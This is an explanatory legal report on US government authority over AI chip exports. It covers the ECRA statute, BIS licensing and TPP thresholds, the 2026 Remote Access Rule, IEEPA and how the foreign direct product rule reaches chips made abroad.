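# US Government Authority over AI Chip Exports: Legal Basis, Reach and Limits

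## What US export controls on AI chips are, and what full authority would mean

US export controls on AI chips are federal rules that forbid anyone to supply certain powerful processors to certain foreign places or buyers, or for certain uses abroad, without US government permission. These chips do the calculations needed to train and run AI models, and companies install them by the thousand in data centers. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100, H200 and B200. The rules also cover servers that contain such chips.

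The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Department of Commerce, writes the rules and issues the licenses. Congress granted the underlying power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), and BIS uses it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS most recently explained its reasons for the controls in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026 and is called the Remote Access Rule in this report. BIS argues there that a foreign actor with enough computing power can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the official term.

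### Licenses, and who decides on them

A license is BIS's permission for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. The license requirement determines whether a seller has to apply, and the license review policy, which BIS announces in advance, indicates how the application is likely to be decided. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval unless there is a problem, and denial under a presumption of denial unless they can overcome it. Case-by-case review carries no presumption either way. License exceptions are standing permissions that let a seller proceed without applying if the transaction meets set conditions.

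A presumption of denial comes close to a ban, partly because few sellers apply for a license under it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, reasoning that companies are more likely to apply when denial isn't presumed.

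Under the January 2026 rule, "BIS and reviewing agencies" judge each application together. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy have long been involved in such matters. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) lists them, with Commerce, as the interagency group that reviewed the controls on computers. The agencies' relative influence can change. BIS's announcement of the Remote Access Rule credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's security staff, with writing and directing it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. The Remote Access Rule also allows the Secretary of Commerce to extend a license requirement to more countries after consulting either the Secretary of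 State or the President's national security adviser.

The rules cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country. If a distributor in California ships a server with eight H200s to Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer sends the server on to Jakarta, that is a reexport. If the Indonesian owner then sells it to someone else in Indonesia, or puts it to a different use without moving it, that is an in-country transfer. Because the definition covers such changes, BIS has a basis for regulating a chip after its sale.

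Under the January 2026 rule, an application to ship H200s from the United States to a user in China can get case-by-case review if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The presumption of denial still applies if the same chips would reach China as a reexport from a third country, or if the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China.

### How a chip comes under control

BIS keeps a catalog of controlled goods, software and technology, the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers the computers that contain them. Brand and type make no difference: graphics processors, Google-style tensor processors and custom-built chips all qualify if they are powerful enough. The main yardstick is total processing performance, or TPP, which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing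 Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as follows, added up over all the processing units on the chip:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), which is the step that AI models repeat most. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count this step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS often matches a figure on the chip's datasheet. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles. Many chips work about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length puts the two speeds on one scale.

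Nvidia's H100 peaks at 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.75 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16 = 15,832. The law-news site National Law Review (2026) gives the same figure for the H200. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts. Manufacturers also quote faster speeds for sparse data, where the chip can skip the zeros, but these do not count, as Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration v.2* (2026) explains. That document is a customs form for the 2026 US tariff on chips, which uses the same TPP definition.

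A chip falls under 3A090 if its TPP is 4,800 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its "performance density", roughly its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. BIS added the density test in October 2023 because buyers could otherwise combine many weaker chips to get the same computing power, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A lower tier of the entry covers somewhat weaker or less dense chips and requires licenses for fewer destinations. The entry excludes chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers, which exempts many gaming processors.

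The 4,800 threshold dates from October 2022. The H100 scores about three times that figure, the B200 (36,000) seven and a half times and the newer B300 (54,000) more than eleven times. Because the threshold is fixed while chips keep getting faster, the controls cover a growing share of new products even if BIS does not change the rules. In 2006, BIS had to replace an older measure of computer speed that no longer separated ordinary machines from specialized supercomputers.

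TPP also doesn't measure memory speed, which matters a good deal for running large models. The H200 has much faster memory than the H100 but the same TPP. The January 2026 rule on sales to China therefore limits both, setting TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, is just under the first limit.

For groups of chips BIS uses aggregate TPP, which is simply the sum. A thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million.

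### Places, buyers and uses

Most covered chips can still go to most countries without a license. Whether a sale needs one depends on where the chip is going, who will receive it and how it will be used.

A destination-based control depends on where the chips are going. Since November 19, 2026, a seller has needed a license to ship a server of H100s to a Brazilian university, whatever the university's record, because BIS put Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand on the list of destinations that require one. Buyers in these five countries that are headquartered in the United States or have an ultimate parent there are exempt if the seller files reports.

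An end-user control depends on the buyer. The standard example is the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that nobody may supply with controlled items without a license. A broader end-user control applies to AI chips. Sellers need a license to supply them to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another restricted country, wherever the company takes delivery. A Beijing firm therefore cannot get around the rules by ordering H100s for its office in Paris. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in guidance of May 31, 2026, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Wise, 2026). BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published in June, clarifies that the guidance also covers servers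 and other products containing the chips.

An end-use control depends on what the item will be used for. Under the Remote Access Rule, a supplier needs a license to sell covered chips to a data center in, say, Norway if it knows the data center will give restricted-country companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the equivalent of 758 H100s. BIS can also impose a license requirement by notifying a particular company in writing that particular items carry too great a risk of such use, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains.

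These controls overlap, so a seller who satisfies one must still satisfy any others that apply. The United Arab Emirates got favorable treatment in July 2026, with a presumption of approval for most chip sales, but Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) notes that the data-center control still applies there.

The rules identify destinations mostly by country group. The most important is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It has 22 members by the National Law Review's count, including China, Russia and Iran. Hong Kong counts as part of China, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Macau is not in the group, so BIS has to name it separately each time. Groups D:1 and D:4, which cover countries that raise national-security or missile concerns, add other destinations, which in 2023 included Saudi Arabia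 and Vietnam. Below, a "restricted-country company" means one whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, is in Macau or a D:5 country.

### From October 2022 to November 2026

The current controls began with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Since then the government has widened them, narrowed them, and left one worldwide rule formally in place for 22 months without enforcing it.

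| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls on advanced AI chips for China |
| October 2023 | New thresholds; license requirement for dozens more countries and for restricted-country companies anywhere |
| December 2024 | Longer reach over goods made abroad; tighter rules on chips and chipmaking |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, with licensing for the whole world |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
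| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for H200-class sales to China |
| March 2026 | Commerce Department drafts, then withdraws, a rule requiring permission for AI chip exports to any country |
| July 2026 | Easier terms for the United Arab Emirates |
| November 2026 | Remote Access Rule; formal end of the AI Diffusion Rule |

### What "comprehensive" authority would mean

A government can have broad power over some parts of the chip trade and narrow power over others, so asking whether the United States has "comprehensive" authority makes little sense without saying over what. The issue can be divided into five questions.

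1. Which chips? Full authority would take in any processor useful for AI, including one that a foreign company designed and made abroad.
2. Which countries? It would extend to every country, close allies included.
3. Which customers? The government could require a license for any buyer, or single out buyers by ownership or conduct.
4. Which uses after sale? It could forbid or permit what an owner does with a chip years after delivery, including renting out its computing power.
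5. On what terms? It could attach whatever conditions it liked to a license, from security checks to a share of the revenue.

Export controls can have a wide geographic reach and still be mild for some countries. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS claimed worldwide authority but let eligible chips go to 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, without individual licenses, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes.

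Each question also involves three different things: the legal authority to require a license, the use of that authority, and effective control over where chips and their computing power end up. People who argue about "US control" of AI chips often confuse the three.

The Entity List shows that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can stop using a legal power without giving it up. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *BIS Significantly Expands Restricted Parties Through a New 50 Percent Rule* (2025). Six weeks later BIS suspended the change for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026), a digest of regulatory notices.

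BIS and its critics disagree about whether US export controls covered rented computing power before November 2026. For several years Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently rented time on them in data centers in Southeast Asia. BIS had earlier advised, in a passage quoted by WilmerHale, that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR", since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already restricted the supply of chips for such rentals, a reading that the National Law Review treats with open sarcasm. If BIS is right, it had the authority and a rule but did not enforce it. If its critics are right, no rule applied until November 2026, and the government may lack the authority even now.

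Smuggling is a different case, because nobody disputes the authority or the rule. Sales of advanced chips to China have required a license since 2022. Yet BIS chose its five new countries because it saw an unacceptable risk that chips sold there would be diverted. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) ties that choice to concerns that chips are reaching China and other restricted destinations without authorization.

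## The statute behind the controls

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, so BIS needs a statute to forbid chip sales abroad. That statute is ECRA, which became law on August 13, 2018 as part of the annual defense authorization act. It is codified in chapter 58 of title 50 of the US Code, beginning at section 4801. Neither AI nor semiconductors appears in the sections that grant the power to control exports.

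### What Congress granted

Section 4812 of the U.S. Code contains the main grant of authority. It says the President "shall control" exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. The President must also control what US persons do anywhere in the world in connection with nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, factories for chemical-weapon ingredients, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. Congress added "security" to that list in 2022.

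The power over US persons does not depend on controlled goods. An American engineer who maintains a data center for a foreign intelligence service may need a license even if no chip in the building has any connection to the United States. If she does the same work for a private Chinese retailer, BIS can require a license only if the transaction involves a controlled item, because AI and advanced computing are not on the statute's list of activities that trigger this power.

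The U.S. Code's *Export Control Reform* chapter defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology. A service is none of these, which is why people dispute whether ECRA covers rented computing power. ECRA also defines in-country transfer in nearly the same words as BIS's regulations, so the power to regulate a chip after its sale comes from Congress itself. However, Congress never defined "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Its definition of "controlled" uses the phrase without explaining it, and BIS has filled the gap with its own regulations.

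Section 4813 of the U.S. Code lists 16 tasks that the Secretary of Commerce must carry out on the President's behalf. The Secretary keeps the list of controlled items and a list of foreign persons and end uses that threaten national security. The Secretary also requires licenses "as appropriate", attaches conditions to them, suspends or revokes them, creates exceptions, seizes goods, and notifies individual companies that they need a license. The last task is to take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter", unless another law prohibits it. BIS's rules are enforceable because section 4819 makes it unlawful to violate any regulation, order or license that BIS issues under the statute.

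Congress set rules for the licensing process in section 4815 (U.S. Code, 2023). Other agencies must take part in decisions, and applicants must be able to learn the status of their application and the reason for a denial. Congress said that BIS should generally decide within 30 days, but did not require it. It also banned fees for license applications.

The same section contains one ground on which the Secretary must refuse a license. Applications have to fail if the export would do significant harm to the US defense industrial base, which Congress defined as any of these:

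- less availability of a US-made item that the Defense Department or another agency is likely to buy for national security
- less US production of an item that came out of federally funded defense or security research
- fewer jobs for US persons whose skills are necessary to keep making an item that the Defense Department is likely to buy

This test would require the government to deny a license, even for a buyer in Britain, if sales to foreign data centers left the Pentagon unable to get enough of an American-made processor. It fits most AI chips poorly, though, because they are made in Taiwan.

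### Emerging technologies

Section 4817 seems suited to controls on AI because it requires an ongoing interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by certain older controls. But Congress attached more procedure to it than to any other part of the grant. The process must include a public comment period, and the agencies must consider how foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would slow its spread. The Secretary of State must then propose the technology to the relevant multilateral export control regimes, which are groups of countries that agree on common control lists. If a regime hasn't added the technology after three years, the responsible agency head may decide whether national security justifies keeping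 the unilateral US control.

Little of this restricts sales of finished chips. ECRA's definition of technology refers to information needed to develop, produce or use an item, which fits the design files for an H200 better than the H200 itself. Section 4817 also lists "a finished item and associated technology" separately. The word "includes" in the definition leaves some room for a broader reading, but on the more natural one BIS can control chips under its general powers in sections 4812 and 4813 without the comment period or the three-year test.

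### The limits, and whether they bind

Congress put most of the limits in section 4811, the "Statement of policy". The policy is to use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for either of two purposes. One is to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential in a way that harms US national security. The other is to "significantly" further US foreign policy or to fulfill international obligations.

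The remaining limits differ a good deal in how firmly Congress phrased them.

| Provision | Limit | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 4811(3) | Consider the effect on US technological leadership when imposing controls | "must be evaluated on an ongoing basis" |
| 4811(5) | Work with the multilateral regimes | "should be coordinated" |
| 4811(6) | Restrain US-only controls on goods widely available elsewhere | "should be limited" |
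| 4811(11) | Use the power for the stated objectives | "only in furtherance of all" |
| 4812(b)(3) | Try to get other governments to adopt similar controls | "shall", "seek to secure" |
| 4813(a)(6) | Assess whether foreign alternatives make a control ineffective | "shall", "establish a process" |

Courts usually treat a statute's policy statement as a guide to interpreting its other provisions, not as a source of duties. ECRA's is harder to set aside because the statute words it as a condition on the grant of power. Section 4812 has the President exercise the power "in order to carry out" the policy, and paragraph (11) of the policy statement lets the government use it "only in furtherance of all of the objectives" in the preceding ten paragraphs.

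Read literally, however, paragraph (11) would be impossible to satisfy, because the objectives include making it easier for US forces to operate alongside NATO allies, and refusing to let a company in Shenzhen buy an H200 doesn't help with that. A workable reading is that the government has to pursue the objectives together and can't adopt a control for a purpose outside them. Even this reading excludes very little, because one of the listed purposes is "to carry out the foreign policy of the United States".

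The rules on foreign alternatives place only weak limits on export controls. If a Chinese manufacturer could supply Malaysian data centers with as many chips as they wanted, comparable to an American chip that needs a license, the Secretary would need a process for finding this out and a "mechanism to address that disparity". The statute does not say the Secretary must then lift the control. Paragraph (6) adds that unilateral controls should be limited to protecting "specific" security and foreign policy interests, but BIS could argue that it has met this condition by naming one. The President must seek other governments' cooperation on multilateral controls, but the United States can act alone if they refuse.

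The AI Diffusion Rule shows how these limits work in practice. In the rule, officially titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS wrote that it had determined the expanded controls to be "necessary" for national security and foreign policy. In comments of April 2025, SIA (2025), the trade association for US semiconductor companies, called the rule "poorly calibrated" and "uninformed by accurate data", and warned that it could undermine US leadership. SIA objected that the rule covered "a vast array of mainstream computing products", including consumer ones, regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. These complaints closely match the statute, which calls for full consideration of the economic effect, no more control than necessary, and protection of US technological leadership.

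BIS stopped enforcing the rule the next month, and no court ever decided who was right. A court might not have been able to, since Congress exempted ECRA from ordinary court review. The main check Congress left is an annual report, which section 4824 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary to submit to it by December 31. The report must cover how well the controls address security threats, how they affect US scientific and technological leadership, and how they compare with other countries' controls.

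The provisions that use "should" are advice, but the economic review and the necessity test legally bind the executive branch, and a President who openly ignored them would be acting unlawfully. However, the executive judges for itself whether it has met them, and an official who writes a few pages on economic effects and states that a control is necessary has probably done enough.

### A license requirement for every country

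The AI Diffusion Rule and the draft rule of March 2026 were both based on the assumption that BIS could require a license for chip exports to any country. The statute's text supports that assumption well.

Section 4812 contains no list of countries, so it covers exports to Canada as well as China. The policy statement refers to the military potential of "any other country or combination of countries". Where Congress did single out countries, it set minimum requirements. Section 4813 requires a license for items that could strengthen a government's military or its ability to support terrorism, if the Secretary of State has found that the government supports terrorism. Section 4817 requires licenses "at a minimum" for sending emerging technology to countries under a US embargo. If these are only minimums, BIS can require more. Congress also told the Secretary of Commerce to create exceptions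 "as warranted", which fits a system where the license requirement is broad and exceptions narrow it.

In the Export Administration Act of 1979, ECRA's predecessor, Congress declared a policy "to encourage trade with all countries" that had diplomatic or trading relations with the United States, except where the President found such trade to be against the national interest. Congress left that encouragement out of ECRA's policy statement but kept the 1979 law's "only after full consideration" clause.

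The practical argument for applying the controls to allies is that a chip shipped to Rotterdam could be resold to a buyer who couldn't lawfully have ordered it. If BIS exempts a country entirely, it loses both the paperwork and the chance to refuse the export.

Opponents can start from the phrase "only to the extent necessary". Selling servers to a Danish hospital adds nothing to any military potential that threatens the United States, so the security purpose in paragraph (1) can justify a license requirement only if there is evidence that chips sold to Denmark are likely to be sent on elsewhere. Congress also wrote that controls should be "tailored to focus on" core technologies capable of posing a serious threat, and that US persons must be competitive in global markets. When it told the President to stop unauthorized technology transfers, it added "particularly with respect to countries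 that may pose a significant threat". Most of the policy statement describes a system aimed at dangerous buyers, dangerous uses and a few dangerous governments. The duty to seek other governments' cooperation also supports this reading, because an ally that has to apply to Washington for its own chips has less reason to copy Washington's rules.

The government has the stronger argument that the power exists. Congress knew how to write country limits and didn't write one here, and officials make the first judgment about what is "necessary". The objections have more force against particular versions of a worldwide rule. A requirement with standing exceptions for close allies, like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, is easier to defend as no more than necessary than a requirement that applies equally to everyone. A rule used mainly to extract concessions from friendly governments could hardly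 be justified by the military purpose. BIS would have to argue that the rule was necessary to further US foreign policy "significantly", a looser test that the rule could still fail. Opponents would also invoke the major questions doctrine, the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear authorization from Congress for powers of vast economic or political significance.

The current rules avoid most of this difficulty. The Remote Access Rule removed the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licensing framework, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The new data-center control also applies worldwide, but BIS can tie it to the specific threat of use by companies from restricted countries, even when the data center is in Denmark.

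### From temporary power to permanent power

For most of the twentieth century, Congress gave the President control over exports for a few years at a time. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, trace the earliest controls to the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime measure. Congress passed another control law in 1940 that was meant to expire after two years, but the country was at war by then and Congress extended it, then did so again in 1945, 1946 and 1947. The National Academies write that the short extensions and accompanying hearings suggest Congress still saw export controls as a temporary effect of the war. The Export Control Act of 1949 continued the controls into the Cold War.

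The 1979 Act also had an expiry date, under section 4622 of the U.S. Code. The Congressional Research Service's *The Export Administration Act* describes a division in Congress between members who wanted to free up exports and those who put security first. Several attempts at reauthorization failed because the two sides could not agree on a new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls*. The Act lapsed in 1984, 1990 and 1994, was revived each time, and expired for the last time in August 2001.

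Each time, the President kept the regulations alive by declaring a national emergency under IEEPA, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. From August 2001 until August 2018, the whole system for commercial goods depended on an emergency that the President had to renew every year. ECRA still reflects this in its definition of the Export Administration Regulations, which covers the rules that the government "promulgated, maintained, and amended" under IEEPA before 2018. Congress also had to repeal the 1979 Act, which had expired 17 years earlier, "as continued in effect" under IEEPA, in the words of a note that the U.S. Code reprints.

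ECRA has no expiry date. A Congressional Research Service report on the export control system discusses this under the heading "Permanent Statutory Authority". Congress can still set time limits on export control authority. In April 2024, it passed a law placing certain foreign-made goods bound for Iran under US export controls. That authority expires in April 2031.

Under the 1979 Act, the President could keep the power to control exports only if Congress renewed it or the President declared an emergency. The President now keeps that power unless Congress passes a bill to remove it, which the President can veto.

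### What IEEPA could still supply

Congress left IEEPA, the older emergency law, in place. Under section 4825, ECRA generally does not change other laws that authorize export controls. If a court held that ECRA didn't cover part of the chip controls, the President could therefore try to restore that part under IEEPA.

To use IEEPA, the President would have to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. This isn't much of an obstacle, since Presidents have declared dozens of such emergencies, including one over export controls that lasted for the 17 years before ECRA. The President could then regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. This power covers more than ECRA's commodities, software and technology, and its most obvious use would be to control services such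 as rented computing power. IEEPA also lacks ECRA's policy statement, so the government would not have to consider the economic effect first or limit its controls on goods available from other countries. It could use the power only to deal with the declared threat.

Even under IEEPA, a chip that a Chinese company designs and makes with no American input would remain out of reach, because the statute covers only persons and property subject to US jurisdiction. Challengers could also cite the Supreme Court's ruling against IEEPA tariffs as a recent example of the statute's limits, although export restrictions are a much more traditional use of it.

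Under the U.S. Code, the President may not use IEEPA to regulate, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that transfer nothing of value, or donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine. The exemption that matters most for AI covers information and informational materials, including publications, films and artworks in any format.

Section 4813(b) of ECRA bars the government from using the statute to regulate any item that IEEPA's exemptions protect. The only exception is for donations, whose protection the President can lift by making a finding.

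The informational exemption hardly matters for physical chips, since a processor is not a publication. The harder cases involve data. The AI Diffusion Rule added a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A company could argue that a file of numbers is information, and a cloud provider could argue the same about the text or images its foreign customers receive. Two federal judges relied partly or wholly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government would probably answer that the exemption does not cover exports that the 1979 Act controlled on national security grounds. Whether that exception still works after Congress repealed the 1979 controls is open to dispute. Rules on hardware avoid this question, which may be one reason to regulate the chip rather than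 the output.

### Who exercises the power

Congress gave the power to the President, and the statute sets out whom the President should work through. Under section 4814, the President "shall rely on" the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". Under section 4813, the Secretary of Commerce acts on the President's behalf "in consultation with" State, Defense and Energy, and with others as appropriate. Congress also recommended that the government follow Executive Order 12981, a 1995 order under which those departments review license applications and can appeal disagreements, ultimately to the President.

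Neither provision names the Treasury Department or the National Security Council. Yet when BIS (2026) announced the Remote Access Rule on November 15, 2026, it made the unusual statement that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" those two bodies.

The case that this is lawful is fairly simple. The power belongs to the President, the National Security Council is the President's staff, and Treasury is one of the "other" agencies the President may rely on. Treasury also runs most US economic sanctions, and section 4825 requires the government to coordinate export controls with sanctions. ECRA does not specify who must write the first draft of a rule, and BIS issued this one under its own name as part of its regulations.

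Past Presidents have also chosen how to divide the power. Under the export law of 1969, an executive order reprinted in the U.S. Code delegated most of the President's authority to the Secretary of Commerce, kept two powers for the President and gave another, on terrorism, to the Secretary of State. In January 2019 President Trump delegated one ECRA function, reviewing how agencies settle their disputes over licenses, to the Secretary of Commerce. He required the Secretary to coordinate the review through the process that governs the National Security Council. The Council's involvement in export controls is therefore not new, though coordinating a review is a much smaller role than writing a rule.

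A challenger would argue that Congress gave certain tasks to the Secretary of Commerce by name, such as requiring licenses and maintaining the control list, and expected the Secretary to exercise judgment after hearing from State, Defense and Energy. A Secretary who merely signs what another department wrote arguably hasn't exercised that judgment. BIS's announcement mentions none of the three departments, which leaves open whether BIS consulted them. It is also unclear who weighed the economic effect, which Congress wanted the government to consider before using the power.

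This objection looks weak against the rule as a whole, because the President can direct the Secretary and the Secretary did issue it. It may be stronger against later steps. Under the Remote Access Rule, the Secretary can add a country to the license requirement after consulting only the President's national security adviser, who heads none of the three departments that section 4813 names. If the Secretary added a country such as India this way, the government would have to argue that "as appropriate" makes consultation with State, Defense and Energy optional too. The words can be read that way, but they more naturally apply only to the "other Federal agencies" that come just before them.

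## How US law reaches chips made abroad

Taiwanese factories make most of the advanced AI chips that American companies design, and many of those chips reach their buyers without entering the United States. BIS's power over a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia, for example, comes from tests in part 734 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS wrote those tests because Congress did not define "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" in ECRA.

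A product that meets any of these tests is "subject to the EAR", although the seller may not need a license. BIS's license requirements don't apply to a product that fails every test. BIS says that part 734 shows how far it has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority, which leaves room for new tests.

### US-made goods and US parts

Everything inside the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods only passing through from one foreign country to another. US-origin items are also subject to it, wherever they are. A processor made in Arizona stays under BIS's jurisdiction after a buyer takes it to Jakarta, even if foreign owners have resold it many times.

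Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product that contains American parts is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin content makes up more than 25 percent of its value, or more than 10 percent if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran or Cuba. Content is controlled, roughly speaking, if it would need a license when shipped to the same destination separately. If a German company builds a $200,000 laboratory instrument around one Arizona-made processor worth $30,000, the US share is 15 percent, so the instrument is subject to the EAR if sold to Iran but not if sold to Brazil. An AI server with eight such processors would be far over either limit.

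In some cases BIS allows no de minimis exception. Certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon, are subject to the EAR if they contain any US content and will be used to make the most advanced chips. BIS doesn't apply this rule if the exporting country has put the machines on its own control list, as Japan did in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. The Remote Access Rule also overrides the de minimis allowance for covered US-origin chips that a seller knows will end up in a data center serving restricted-country companies above the permitted level. Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the rule still covers the chips when they are built into a foreign product.

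However, the de minimis rule counts only US-origin content. As worded, it does not count an H200 made in Taiwan toward the US share of a foreign server, even though an American company designed the chip. BIS needs the foreign direct product rule to reach chips made in Taiwan.

### The foreign direct product rule

Under this rule, BIS claims jurisdiction over foreign goods because of how someone made them, not what they contain. It can cover a product with no US-origin content at all, as Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology* explains. The EAR define a direct product as something "produced directly by the use of technology or software". A foreign-made chip can qualify in either of two ways:

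- **Through technology.** The chip is the direct product of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as an American company's design files.
- **Through the plant.** The chip comes from a factory that is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or from a factory with a "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

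The regulations contain a dozen versions of the rule, each for a particular mix of products, destinations and buyers. The advanced computing version, § 734.9(h), matters most for AI chips. It covers a chip or server only if the item falls under 3A090, 4A090 or a few related entries, and the technology used to make it falls under one of 27 entries covering semiconductors, computers, telecommunications and information security. Several of those 27 cover low-grade technology that companies can send to most countries without a license.

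BIS has widened the geographic part in stages. The October 2022 version covered chips going to China. According to Mondaq, BIS extended it in October 2023 to chips for restricted-country companies anywhere in the world. In January 2025, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended it to chips going to "any location worldwide", so every sale now meets the geographic condition. BIS rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide wording, which Morrison Foerster describes as a major development.

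BIS had practical reasons to keep its jurisdiction worldwide. If the direct product rule didn't extend to Brazil, a license requirement for Brazil would miss chips shipped there from Taiwan. The new control on data centers applies in every country, so it needs the same reach. Worldwide jurisdiction also lets BIS add a country to the license list without first establishing jurisdiction there.

### A Californian chip for a Brazilian buyer

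Suppose a company in California designs a chip with the specifications of an H200. A foundry, or contract chip manufacturer, makes it in Taiwan, and a distributor ships it from there to a data center in São Paulo. The analysis goes as follows:

1. The chip has never been in the United States and comes from a Taiwanese factory, so neither its location nor its origin makes it subject to the EAR.
2. It contains no American-made parts, so the de minimis rule doesn't apply.
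3. The foundry worked from the Californian company's design files, which are US technology under one of the listed entries. The chip is therefore a direct product of that technology. The foundry's equipment probably leads to the same result, but one link is enough.
4. The chip's TPP is more than three times the threshold, so it falls under 3A090.
5. Brazil is covered because the rule applies worldwide. The chip is subject to the EAR.
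6. The shipment from Taiwan to Brazil is a reexport, so it needs a license under the Remote Access Rule unless the buyer qualifies for the exemption for US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries.

In October 2026 the chip would have been subject to the EAR in the same way, but in practice an ordinary Brazilian buyer could have received it without a license because BIS wasn't enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule.

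### A Chinese chip from a foreign foundry

Suppose a company in Shenzhen designs its own AI processor, with a TPP of 6,000, and hires a foundry in South Korea to make it. No American company designed, made or sold the chip. It is still subject to the EAR if the designers used American design software that falls under one of the listed entries, or if any essential machine in the factory is a direct product of listed US technology. A modern foundry would find it hard to avoid both. BIS (2025) takes the view, in explaining its January 2025 rule for foundries, that nobody can produce the most advanced chips without US technology, software and tools.

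Delivery to Shenzhen, or to the company's Singapore office, therefore requires a license, and BIS applies a presumption of denial.

US export controls may apply to the design files before the foundry has made anything. The advanced computing rule separately covers technology that a company from a restricted country develops for producing a chip or a mask, the stencil that carries the circuit pattern. If the Shenzhen engineers created their files with listed American software, the files themselves can be a foreign direct product, and BIS then has jurisdiction over them when the Chinese company sends them to South Korea.

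### What foundries must presume

The Shenzhen company could try to get around the rule by lying about the chip's performance or by having a shell company in a third country place the order. To catch this, from October 2023 BIS treated any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign, and foundries had to look more closely at it whatever the customer told them about its performance.

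By January 2025 BIS had concluded that the warning sign wasn't enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the 3A090 threshold. A customer could also order a chip just under the limit and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Foundries couldn't always tell whether a chip was over the threshold, because contracts may bar them from examining a customer's confidential design files and performance is difficult to estimate from a design file. BIS wrote that the risk was "not hypothetical" and that it had seen persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies.

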